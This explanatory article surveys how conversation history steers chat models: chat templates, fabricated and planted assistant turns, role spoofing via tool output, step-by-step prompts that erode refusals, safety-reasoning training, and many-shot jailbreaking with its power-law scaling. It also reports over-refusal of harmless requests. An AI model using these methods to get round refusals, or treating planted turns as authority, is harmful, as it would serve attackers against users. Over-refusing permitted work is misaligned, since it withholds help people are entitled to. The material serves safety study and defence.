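# How conversation history steers chat models: reasoning before answers, seeded earlier turns, and which context to trust

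## What is a chat model's conversation history, and who can write to it?

A chat model is a large language model trained to reply to messages; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Its conversation history is the earlier text it receives along with the newest message, including its own past replies. Each message in the history is called a turn and comes from the user, the assistant (the format's name for the model) or a tool such as a web search. The model has no other record of the chat. It computes each reply from this text and its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone who can change the text can change the reply.

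Developers routinely use conversation history to steer a model when they ask for reasoning before an answer or put worked examples before a question. Attackers use it too, for instance by inserting an earlier turn in which the assistant appears to have agreed to something it should refuse. Both uses depend on how software turns a chat into input for the model.

### From messages to a stream of tokens

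A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* as an example. "Charles" is a very likely next token. The software picks it, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, and now "Darwin" is probably the most likely token. A long reply takes many of these rounds, and each one uses the prompt plus everything the model has written so far.

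If the tokens of the reply are w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product with one factor per token:

P(reply | history) = P(w₁ | history) × P(w₂ | history, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | history, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

*L²M* (2025), a paper on long-context language modelling, gives the same product formula for the probability of any continuation of any opening text. With made-up numbers for the Darwin case, if "Charles" has a probability of 0.8 and "Darwin" has a probability of 0.95 after "Charles", the two-token answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

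The history appears in every factor, so an edit to one early turn can shift the probability of every token in the reply. From the second factor onwards, each factor also includes the reply's earlier tokens. The formula has no term for authorship, so the model can use information about who wrote a passage only if that information is in the text, as more tokens.

A role label is a marker that indicates whether a stretch of text comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. Developers keep a chat as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and a set of formatting rules called the chat template converts the list into one continuous sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, says, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". The markers differ even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were built from the same base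 model, and the guide warns that the wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which compares models from several families, also notes that each family has its own special sequences for the system, user and tool roles.

A format that OpenAI (2025) documents for its gpt-oss models shows the conversion on a small scale. Take a chat about arithmetic. As a list, with the role first and the content second, it is: (user, "What is 2 + 2?"), (assistant, "2 + 2 = 4."), (user, "What about 9 / 2?"). The template turns this into a single run of text. With the markers described in words and set in italics, the model receives:

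> *start of message* user *start of content* What is 2 + 2? *end of message* *start of message* assistant *channel marker* final *start of content* 2 + 2 = 4. *end of message* *start of message* user *start of content* What about 9 / 2? *end of message* *start of message* assistant

The word "final" marks text meant for the user, as opposed to the model's reasoning. The model's input ends with a label that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Without that label, Hugging Face notes, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

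The flattened text also omits some of what the model wrote. The gpt-oss model wrote a line or two of reasoning before answering the first question with "2 + 2 = 4." OpenAI's documentation tells developers to drop that reasoning before the next question, unless the model is in the middle of using a tool. The same documentation ranks the roles for when instructions conflict, with system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. The assistant's own earlier words are therefore supposed to carry less authority than the user's.

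The markers are special tokens that only the template can produce. If a user types the same characters, the software splits them into several ordinary tokens (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*). In principle, the tokens therefore always show where each message really begins and ends, but models do not reliably use these boundaries.

### The history travels with every request

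People who use a chat website see one continuing conversation, but the software underneath usually starts afresh with each message. A developer's program sends requests to a model on the provider's computers through an interface called an API. Many of these APIs are stateless, which means that nothing carries over from one request to the next and the program has to send the whole history again. The API described in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* works this way by default. In the examples there, a first request containing only "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 input tokens. To ask a follow-up question, the program sends the greeting, the reply "Hello!" and the new question together, which come to 30 input tokens. OpenAI's guide to conversation state likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless".

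Anthropic and OpenAI can now also store the conversation on their own servers. Anthropic's version is a beta test, dated 2 November in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). This avoids resending the earlier text, but the model still has to work from the same amount of text, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

Under the stateless arrangement, the developer's program controls what the model receives, so it can add turns as well as leave them out. Google's *Manage application history* tells developers to store the list of messages themselves and select the relevant part for each call, since a long conversation will not always fit.

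### Why a model needs the history at all

Sending only the newest message would avoid every problem with the history, but it substantially lowered answer quality in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), which tested this option among several others. The researchers had four models, from the small Qwen3-4B up to GPT-5.2, answer later turns of real conversations from two public collections, with and without the earlier text. GPT-5 judged which answer was better. The researchers classified 36.4% of the later turns as largely self-contained. The rest depended on earlier messages, though often only on the exchange just before.

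Some user messages make sense only alongside earlier ones. In one conversation, a user asks for citations and references and then writes, "The second one is not working." A model that cannot see the list has no way to tell which reference the user means. In another, the user asks for a storage design and then sends corrections about data volumes and existing hardware, which make sense only next to the original request. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which studies what users are thinking during their chats, has separate labels for follow-ups that build on the previous task, retry it after dissatisfaction, or try a different angle on it. All three kinds depend on the earlier text.

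Developers can also use the conversation history to show the model examples of a task. A developer who wants product reviews sorted into positive and negative can put a few labelled reviews ahead of the new one. Each labelled review is a demonstration, and the model tends to follow the pattern. Jurafsky and Martin class this as in-context learning, because the text in the context changes the model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. A model that ignored its history would lose this ability too, so the practical question is how much weight each part of the history deserves. That depends on the part's provenance, meaning who wrote it and how it got into the context.

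### Four routes into the history

The simplest way to build a conversation history is through a real exchange, in which the user writes the user turns and the model writes the assistant turns. These assistant turns are genuine, meaning that the model produced them in this conversation. The user can't dictate a reply but chooses every question, and each reply becomes part of the text behind the next one. Some services also let people choose among replies. *Use threads with the Cortex Agent REST API*, the manual for the data company Snowflake's agent service, describes how a developer can go back to any earlier assistant message and continue from there on a new branch. A person who does this a few times and keeps the branch where the model was most obliging ends up with a history in which every assistant turn is genuine but has been selected for compliance.

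Assistant turns can also come from the client, meaning the developer's own program. The developer has full control over these turns, as does anyone who has taken over the program or its access key. Anthropic's documentation states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and a developer could type in the "Hello!" in its example. This is useful because demonstrations are often invented exchanges, and a product may carry a conversation over from one model to another. A fabricated turn is one that someone other than the model wrote or altered, and that the program presents as the model's own. Once the template is applied, a fabricated turn has the same assistant label as a genuine one.

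Prefill is text placed at the start of the model's next reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic's interface rejects prefill for models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation, but still accepts developer-written assistant turns earlier in the history.

Someone using an ordinary chat website has neither option. As Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, such a user can only submit a message, and the template labels all of it as the user's. The message can still contain text that looks like a transcript, often for innocent reasons, as when somebody pastes in an old chat and asks for a summary. But because the model receives the message and the history as one sequence, it may mistake the pasted lines for earlier turns in the current conversation. Wei and colleagues measured this by asking models to repeat their own most recent message. They counted a success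 when the answer contained more than half of the planted message and less than half of the real one. Either the user or whoever wrote the pasted text can plant turns this way. A service can screen for its reserved markers, and OpenAI's returned an error when it found them, but Wei and colleagues found that other formats also worked.

Finally, software automatically adds tool results, stored memory and summaries to the history. When a model calls a tool, the developer's program runs the call and appends the output as a new message with a tool label. The developer chooses the tools, but their output may include text from a web page or email, so a stranger can write to the history without access to the chat.

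The authorship of memory and summaries is less clear. Huang and colleagues report that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex clear or compress older material when space runs short, and a growing set of memory tools keeps reusable information in files for later. Snowflake's service periodically condenses the older turns of a long thread into a summary message, which stays hidden unless the developer asks for it. The service controls the summary's timing and form, but the content comes from the earlier turns, so anyone who shaped those turns also influences the summary. A false statement in a web page could enter a summary and then later replies, and by then the tool label that marked it as outside material may be gone.

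### Refusal training and the compliance rate

After its first stage of training, on a very large body of text, a model will continue almost any text it is given. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, which Jurafsky and Martin call instruction tuning. Refusal training likewise makes a refusal the likely continuation of requests the developer wants the model to decline, such as requests for help with a serious crime.

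The probability of a refusal, like that of any other reply, depends on the conversation history. Training may push that probability close to one when a harmful request opens a chat, but this doesn't guarantee the same probability when the request comes forty turns into a conversation, or after a page of text in which the assistant appears to have been answering such requests.

Researchers measure this with the compliance rate, the share of requests that the model carries out. It should be high for harmless requests and low for requests the model should refuse. Papers on attacks call the rate for the second kind the attack success rate. Wei and colleagues report rates of up to 98% on GPT-3.5 and 86% on Llama-3 when they combined a false history with other attack methods. Those models are now far less capable than the best ones available, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

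A compliance rate alone can also mislead, because it mixes the effect of the history with the model's general readiness to do the task. Edelman and colleagues therefore ran each task twice. Their tasks come from AgentDojo, a test environment in which a model does office work while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. In one run the malicious instruction came directly from the user, and in the other it sat inside a tool's output, disguised as a user message. The tools did no filtering of their own, which favored the attacker. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the tasks when the instruction came from the user and 47.8% when it came from the tool output. The figures were 34.8% and 22.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 28.6% and 29.7% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 thus followed the disguised instructions about as often as real user requests. Its lower rate than GPT-5.4's on planted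 instructions reflects less willingness to do these tasks for anybody, rather than better resistance to the disguise.

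## What changes when a model must give its reasons before its answer?

Each token of a model's reply depends on the text before it, so whichever comes first, the answer or the reasons, affects the other. A developer who changes an instruction from "answer, then explain" to "explain, then answer" may therefore get a different answer to the same question.

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. This reasoning improves results on mathematics and other multi-step problems. Its effect on refusals is harder to predict, partly because it is more text that someone can influence.

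### How reasons change the odds of an answer

Let r stand for one set of reasons that the model might write, and let "question" stand for the newest message and everything before it. When the reasons come first, the probability of a given answer is:

P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(answer | r, question)

The sum covers every possible set of reasons and weights each by how likely the model is to write it. In a single chat the model writes only one set, so the formula gives the average over many runs of the same chat.

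Suppose a request is borderline and the model's reasons come in only two kinds (all the numbers here are invented). The model writes cautious reasons, which consider who could get hurt, 70% of the time, and these lead to refusal 95% of the time. It writes task-focused reasons, which go straight to how to do the thing, 30% of the time, and these lead to refusal 40% of the time. The overall refusal rate is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 78.5%. If something earlier in the conversation swaps the 70% and 30%, the rate becomes 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 56.5%. The rate drops 22 points because the model writes cautious reasons less often, even though each kind of reason leads to refusal as often as before.

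Whether asking for reasons helps depends on how often the model refuses when it answers at once. In this example, asking for reasons first lowers the refusal rate to 78.5% if the model would otherwise refuse 90% of the time, but raises it if the model would otherwise refuse 60% of the time. The formula allows either result, so only experiments can show which one a given model produces.

### Early demonstrations with ChatGPT

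A blog post from ChatGPT's early days, *ChatGPT has trouble giving an answer before explaining its reasoning*, shows the order effect in a few simple chats. The blogger defined several small functions inside one conversation. One returned a container for an object, another a word with the same first letter, another a synonym, and the last wrote a poem about the word it received. The blogger asked ChatGPT to run the functions in sequence, starting with "shoe", and to give the result before the steps. ChatGPT wrote a poem about a shoe and then listed steps that ended in "parcel". It had not yet written any of the steps when it began the poem, so "shoe" was the only word it had to work with.

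The blogger also tried to control ChatGPT's conclusion by requiring a "Yes" or "No" before the argument. On the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, ChatGPT usually answered yes. A cosmetic change to the prompt produced a "No", followed by a different and rather half-hearted argument. The trick failed in two other chats, about density and politics. ChatGPT began with the required word, then used loose language to make the argument it would have made anyway. The blogger thought one word might be too few tokens to change the rest of the reply.

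These are single chats with a long-outdated model, and the blogger did not count how often each result occurred. They do show that an opening can steer what follows, though sometimes only weakly. The poem test would probably come out differently with a current reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before its visible reply. The instruction to put the result first would apply only to the visible reply, so the model could work through the steps beforehand.

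### Explanations given after the answer

When someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the model produces a likely continuation of a transcript that already contains that answer. A likely continuation is the sort of justification a person might give, and it need not describe how the model reached the answer. The model processes the earlier text again, so some of the same internal computation may be available to it. But training mostly rewards explanations that people find convincing, and developers have no simple way to check an explanation against the computation it is supposed to describe.

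Reasoning models can also lose access to their earlier reasoning. OpenAI tells developers using its gpt-oss models to drop the chain of thought before the user's next question. If that question is "why did you refuse?", the model has to answer without the reasoning it wrote before refusing.

Reasons that come before the answer can influence it, but they may not, since a model can write several sentences of apparent deliberation about an answer that was already settled. To find out whether the reasoning affects the answers, researchers need to change or remove it and measure how often the answers change.

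### Step-by-step prompts on harmful questions

Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave an early warning about reasoning and refusals in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*. They had a GPT-3 model generate openly harmful questions, then pruned them by hand to a set of 200. They put these questions to three successive versions of GPT-3, with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step", and collected five answers in each condition. They then marked by hand whether each answer encouraged or discouraged the harmful behaviour.

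The oldest version, text-davinci-001, discouraged the behaviour in 19% of its answers without the phrase and 18% with it. For text-davinci-002, the share fell from 19% to 15%. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with an improved form of reinforcement learning, it fell from 78% to 25%, so the phrase undid most of what the newer training had achieved. The small drops in the two older models don't show that they were robust, because they rarely discouraged the behaviour even without the phrase. When a model gave harmful help both with and without the phrase, its step-by-step answer was more detailed.

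Shaikh and colleagues then read 50 of the cases in which the phrase had turned a safe answer into a harmful one. In about 13% of them, the reasoning included a statement that the behaviour was harmful, but the model generally helped anyway. Such a statement therefore does not guarantee a refusal, although the sample contained only cases where the model had failed to refuse.

The paper also reports that the damage from step-by-step reasoning grows with model size and shrinks as models get better at following instructions. Both trends come from its stereotype tests, in which the correct answer is always that the text gives no basis for choosing. On one test, CrowS-Pairs, the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy by 6, 14 and 29 points in three models of increasing size. On another, StereoSet, it lowered accuracy by 4, 10 and 31 points. A third, BBQ, did not fit the size trend, as accuracy rose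 by 15 and 21 points in the smaller models and fell by 5 in the largest. Averaged across the stereotype tests, accuracy fell by about 18 points in text-davinci-002 but rose by 2 in text-davinci-003. When the prompt also explicitly told the model to avoid stereotypes, step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about 12 points in text-davinci-002 and about 1 in text-davinci-003. On the harmful questions, however, text-davinci-003 had by far the largest loss, so the stereotype results don't show that better instruction following had made step-by-step prompts safe.

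A more recent test found almost no effect. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained three versions of each of four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on a small set of safety examples and put the same phrase in front of every test question. Compliance with harmful requests changed by at most 3 percentage points and never exceeded 4% with the phrase in place. Rates this low left room for a large increase like the one in text-davinci-003, but none occurred. On harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", the change in the answer rate ranged from an 8-point drop to a 5-point rise, with no consistent direction.

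In the examples that Shaikh and colleagues print, the phrase begins the model's answer, which makes it a short prefill. Kim and Kim put the phrase in the prompt, so the model could open its reply in any way. A refusal fits awkwardly into a reply that has already begun to lay out steps, so some of the harm in the older experiment may have come from the forced opening rather than the reasoning. This is a guess, because neither experiment compared the two placements on the same models. Kim and Kim's models had also just been through safety training, which may also explain some of the difference.

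### Order matters in the training examples too

A typical refusal in a safety dataset has a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and then a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. In their main experiment, Kim and Kim changed the position of the stock sentence in the replies they used to train their models, and kept the rest as close to the original as possible.

The trained version of Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in the XSTest-Safe test set when the stock sentence came first, 58% when it came in the middle, and 60% when it came at the end. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 4%. The other three models showed the same pattern. Training on the rationale without the stock sentence raised Llama's figure to 71%, and rationales that named the specific request raised it to 80% but also slightly increased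 compliance with harmful requests.

Giving the reasons first may help because the model has a chance to notice that balloons are not houses before it answers. Order may not be the whole explanation, though, because a fixed opening also seems to do damage, even when it is polite and commits the model to nothing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, with no refusal sentence anywhere, Llama's figure fell from 71% to 44%. They suggest that models come to associate a repeated opening with surface features of the request, such as the word "kill". Their measurements of the first token fit this. After training with the stock sentence, the opening of Llama's replies to harmful requests was almost fixed before it had written any explanation. The entropy of its first token (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) was 0.04, compared with 1.11 after training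 on rationales alone.

### Where reasoning models refuse

A chat model without a chain of thought has to start refusing or answering in its first few tokens, while a reasoning model can write hundreds of tokens first. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point at which the outcome becomes fixed in four open models. Three had learned to reason through distillation, which means imitating the output of a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had gone through reinforcement learning and explicit training to reason about safety rules.

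The researchers gathered 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each request, they had a model write five separate chains of thought, then sampled five final replies for each chain. An automatic judge scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and specific help. They then compared the standard deviation across all 25 replies to a request with the standard deviation across the five replies that shared a chain of thought. If a request had two chains, one always leading to a score of 0 and the other always to 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the replies and zero within each chain, so the choice of chain would account for the whole difference.

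Fixing the chain of thought substantially reduced the spread in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B the remaining standard deviation averaged 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model would refuse. Many requests had no spread to begin with because the model refused every time, so they can't be used to test whether the reasoning mattered.

To find where in the reasoning the outcome was settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 requests per model for which different chains of reasoning led to opposite results. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In a distilled version of Llama, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning produced average scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 continuations each. The first noted that somebody was asking for help with a crime,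 and the second took up the problem as if it were the model's own. A second model distilled from the same teacher responded to these openings in a broadly similar way, perhaps because both models had learned the association from the teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome settled more gradually. Its safety training may be the cause, but it also differs from the Llama model in size, design and the rest of its training.

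Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more sceptical about the role of reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, using the model's internal state at the first token of its chain of thought. In four open models, the classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant replies, ranged from 76% to 88%. The first token itself carried almost no information, so the classifier was relying on the model's processing of the request.

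A correct forecast doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. In the invented example above, someone who always predicted a refusal would be right 78.5% of the time before the model had written anything, even though the reasons accounted for all the variation in the outcome. Ri and colleagues have more direct evidence. They cut chains of thought short after 20% of their length, had the model give its final reply several times from that point, and found that the replies nearly always agreed with each other. They also had three other models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal or compliance. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched sides at least once. Most of those switches, 71% to 92% depending on the model, made no statistically significant difference to the final reply. When a switch did make a difference, it nearly always moved the outcome towards the side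 the text had switched to.

The two papers agree more than their framing suggests, as both report that the outcome often settles early. Yamaguchi and colleagues took their sentence-by-sentence evidence from requests chosen because reasoning mattered for them, while Ri and colleagues looked at a broad set of requests and found that reasoning mattered little for most. Reasoning probably affects refusal mainly in a minority of borderline requests.

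Ri and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off in the same models, sampling 32 replies per request in each setting. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed, reasoning made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Reasoning therefore made these models more permissive or stricter overall, but not much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

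Reasoning can also help a model keep refusing when something else pushes it to comply. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that a distilled Llama model always refused. They computed the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, then shifted its activity towards the harmless side while it wrote. This reversed 39% of the refusals when they kept the model's original chain of thought, and 70% when they removed it. The original reasoning, written before any interference, evidently helped maintain some of the refusals. The test was done in a laboratory on one model with 8 billion parameters and requires access to the model's internals. Removing the reasoning of a model trained to reason may also weaken it in other ways. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues summarise suggests that very long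 reasoning can also go with fewer refusals.

### Training models to reason about safety rules

If the reasons a model writes affect whether it refuses, developers can try to train it to write better ones. *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how the company did this for its first reasoning models, the o-series. Earlier methods used written safety rules only to label good and bad answers, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels. In deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the rules and practises applying them in its chain of thought.

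The training has four steps. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, collects the model's chains of thought and answers, and deletes the rules from these examples. Next it trains the model on the examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules when they aren't in the prompt. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a separate model that is given the rules scores the answers. In terms of the formula, the training on examples makes rule-based reasons more likely, and the reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply with the rules.

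OpenAI found that its o1 model did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a range of safety tests. It also refused more malicious requests and fewer harmless ones, although improving one usually worsens the other. The comparison is between whole products with different training, so it can't show how much of the gain came from reasoning about the rules. In its *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI said that training models to reason before answering could bring substantial benefits but also increase the risks that come with greater intelligence.

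Researchers outside the large companies have since built cheaper versions, usually by training a small model on reasoning written by a stronger one. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested seven teacher models and six students. A bigger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Weak teachers could also reduce a student's general ability. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, lost about half of its general ability after training on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

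The students also kept some unsafe behavior from before their safety training. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful request, many of the requests a student had failed on got safe replies more than half the time. During unsafe replies, the student's internal state most resembled that of the same model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight replies and kept the one that least resembled the old model. This reduced attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% in students that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The method requires eight times as much generation and, in students without reinforcement learning, lowered scores by an average of 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge.

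Ri and colleagues compared six training methods from 2025 and 2026. STAR-1 trains a model on about 1,000 examples of reasoning from written policies. R1-ACT adds an explicit step for assessing harm, and SafeKey encourages the model to include a key sentence identifying a danger in its reasoning. ThinkSafe uses safety reasoning that the model itself produces when steered towards refusal. STAIR and RAPO train on preferences between better and worse reasoning, and RAPO is also meant to match the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request. The table gives the results for two of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested. Lower is better in every column.

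| Added training | Qwen3-8B: harmful requests carried out | Qwen3-8B: harmless requests refused | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful requests carried out | GPT-OSS-20B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
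| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

Ri and colleagues chose difficult harmful requests, so the rates are higher than these models would show on standard tests. Every method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests by about 30 percentage points or more, but also made it refuse far more harmless ones. A service that prioritizes preventing harm might accept ThinkSafe's 39-point rise in refusals of harmless requests in return for its 56-point drop in compliance with harmful ones, but a general assistant that refused 45% of such harmless requests would annoy a lot of people.

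GPT-OSS-20B had already gone through deliberative alignment, and four of the six added training methods made it more compliant with harmful requests. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which train on reasoning from outside sources, raised its compliance rate from 26.5% to about 71%. The new examples may have overwritten better safety reasoning the model already had. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use the model's own reasoning, avoided the increase but made the model refuse more harmless requests.

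*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reverses the order again, training models to settle the safety question before they begin to reason. Its models refused most harmful requests and relatively few harmless ones, a better balance than two earlier methods, SafeChain (which protected little) and R2D (which refused too much). The harmless requests were 500 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Most everyday instructions don't resemble harmful requests, so the test is weaker evidence about borderline cases, where reasoning can help most.

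### When reasons help, and when they carry the steering

Giving reasons first helps most when the model has to work something out to understand the request. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request and tells the model to answer without showing the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, finds that the user wants to hide payments from the police, connects this to a rule against helping with crime, and refuses. A model that had to start its reply at once couldn't decode the message first, much as ChatGPT couldn't work out "parcel" before it wrote its poem.

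Reasoning before answering helps less when the model doesn't use it to make the relevant check. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judge sources, with reasoning on and off. All four failed to mark down sources that contained impossible statistics. In both modes, these sources scored within 0.03 of sources with valid statistics.

A model's written reasons can also carry an earlier influence into its answer. Yang and colleagues let their Llama model write a new chain of thought while they interfered with its internal state. The interference reversed 94% of refusals, compared with 39% when the original reasoning was kept. When they stopped interfering and gave the model only the text it had written under interference, it still complied with 48% of the requests it had originally refused. Because answers depend on the reasoning text in this way, forged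 reasoning is dangerous, and a persuasive user can sway the answer by swaying the reasoning.

Adding safety reminders to a model's reasoning also changes its answers. Ri and colleagues tested three methods that insert these reminders as the model writes. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, they reduced compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to between 31% and 38%, but increased refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to between 44% and 49%. The model also changed sides less often in its reasoning. It seems to have continued from the inserted reminder in much the same way whether the request was harmful or harmless.

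Yang and colleagues suggest a defence in which a service looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal state and suppresses the chain of thought, so that nobody can use the reasoning to override the refusal. This should help when the model wrote its reasoning under somebody else's influence, but by their own figures, suppressing its ordinary reasoning raised the reversal rate from 39% to 70%, so the service would first have to tell the two kinds apart.

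## Why do examples in the history set the pattern for the next reply?

Text can steer a reply without giving any reasons. If a shop's chat history contains three customer questions, each answered in one short sentence that ends with a price, the fourth answer will probably take the same form, even though nobody asked for it. This happens because a pattern that appears three times in a model's training text usually continues.

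Examples can override the ordinary meaning of words. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences about finance with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. The models used the swapped labels more often as the number of examples grew. This kind of in-context learning is useful because a developer can teach a model a private labelling scheme in a page of text.

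Any set of examples contains several patterns. In the shop's history, the replies are short, they end with a price, and the assistant answers every question. Nothing in the text marks which of these patterns the developer cares about. If the history instead shows the assistant answering dozens of requests it should refuse, the model can continue that pattern too.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested how far this effect goes. They put up to 256 made-up exchanges ("shots", the field's word for demonstrations) before a final question and varied the number. In one set of tests, the assistant in the exchanges carried out harmful requests. In another, it gave yes-or-no answers typical of a malevolent personality. In a third, it insulted people who asked innocent questions, such as how to start shopping for a guitar.

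Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On the personality questions, about 128 were enough to make all five models in the study adopt the behaviour: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. Claude 2.0's rate of compliance with the harmful requests was still rising at the longest prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, points out that models at the start of 2023 could take in only about 4,000 tokens, so the problem arrived with longer context windows, a feature customers wanted.

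Demonstrations from a mixture of other topics raised compliance on deception requests about as much as demonstrations about deception, while demonstrations from a single other topic did not. So the models did more than copy answers on the same subject. The mixture seems to have taught them something general about how this assistant behaves.

### The power law

To compare models and defences, Anil and colleagues looked at the probability of a harmful reply, which can reveal a trend long before any harmful reply appears. They used the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0 for a certainty and grows as the reply becomes less likely. On average it followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, n:

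−ln P(harmful reply | n demonstrations) = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the model learns from additional demonstrations, and K is a floor that more demonstrations can't lower. For example, if C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 (invented numbers), then with 4 demonstrations the right-hand side is 8 ÷ 2 = 4, so the probability is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. With 64 demonstrations it is 8 ÷ 8 = 1, which gives about 37%, and with 256 it is 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5, which gives about 61%.

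The formula gives the probability of a particular reply, so it translates into a compliance rate only for something like a yes-or-no question. Any exact wording of a reply several paragraphs long is unlikely. For long replies, the slope of the curve is informative but the probability is not. Anil and colleagues measured compliance separately by generating replies and having a classifier judge them.

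On six harmless tests, including trivia, common-sense questions and logic puzzles, more demonstrations also made the base model behind Claude 2.0 more likely to answer correctly, again roughly following a power law. This is good evidence that many-shot prompting exploits ordinary in-context learning rather than a separate flaw, though two different processes can produce curves of the same shape. If the mechanism is shared, suppressing it may also damage the model's ability to learn a labelling scheme from examples.

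Anil and colleagues also give a simplified model of why a power law might arise. In it, the network condenses each demonstration into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and uses only that average to determine its reply. The average of n random draws typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The effects of differences in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, which leaves an error proportional to the square of that amount, or 1/n. The chance of a harmful reply therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. Anil and colleagues did not test whether real models work this way.

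Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a larger α, so they needed fewer demonstrations. A model that is better at learning tasks from examples is likely to learn harmful ones faster too. But on TruthfulQA and the mathematics set GSM8K, two harmless tests run on an older family of models, a formula in which α did not depend on model size fitted well, and size affected only the floor.

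### Why more refusal training only delayed the effect

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve while Claude models went through supervised training and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised C and left α about the same. They then trained against the attack itself, rewarding harmless replies to prompts with up to ten demonstrations. When they tested with up to 30 demonstrations, C had risen again and α had barely changed.

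In the example above, quadrupling the number of demonstrations doubles n^0.5, which cancels the gain from doubling C from 8 to 16, even though that gain looks big at any fixed length. In general, cancelling a doubling of C takes 2^(1/α) times as many demonstrations. The table shows this alongside two changes that would help more. All the numbers are invented.

| Demonstrations | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C doubled to 16 | α halved to 0.25 | K raised to 3 |
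|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% | 3.0% |
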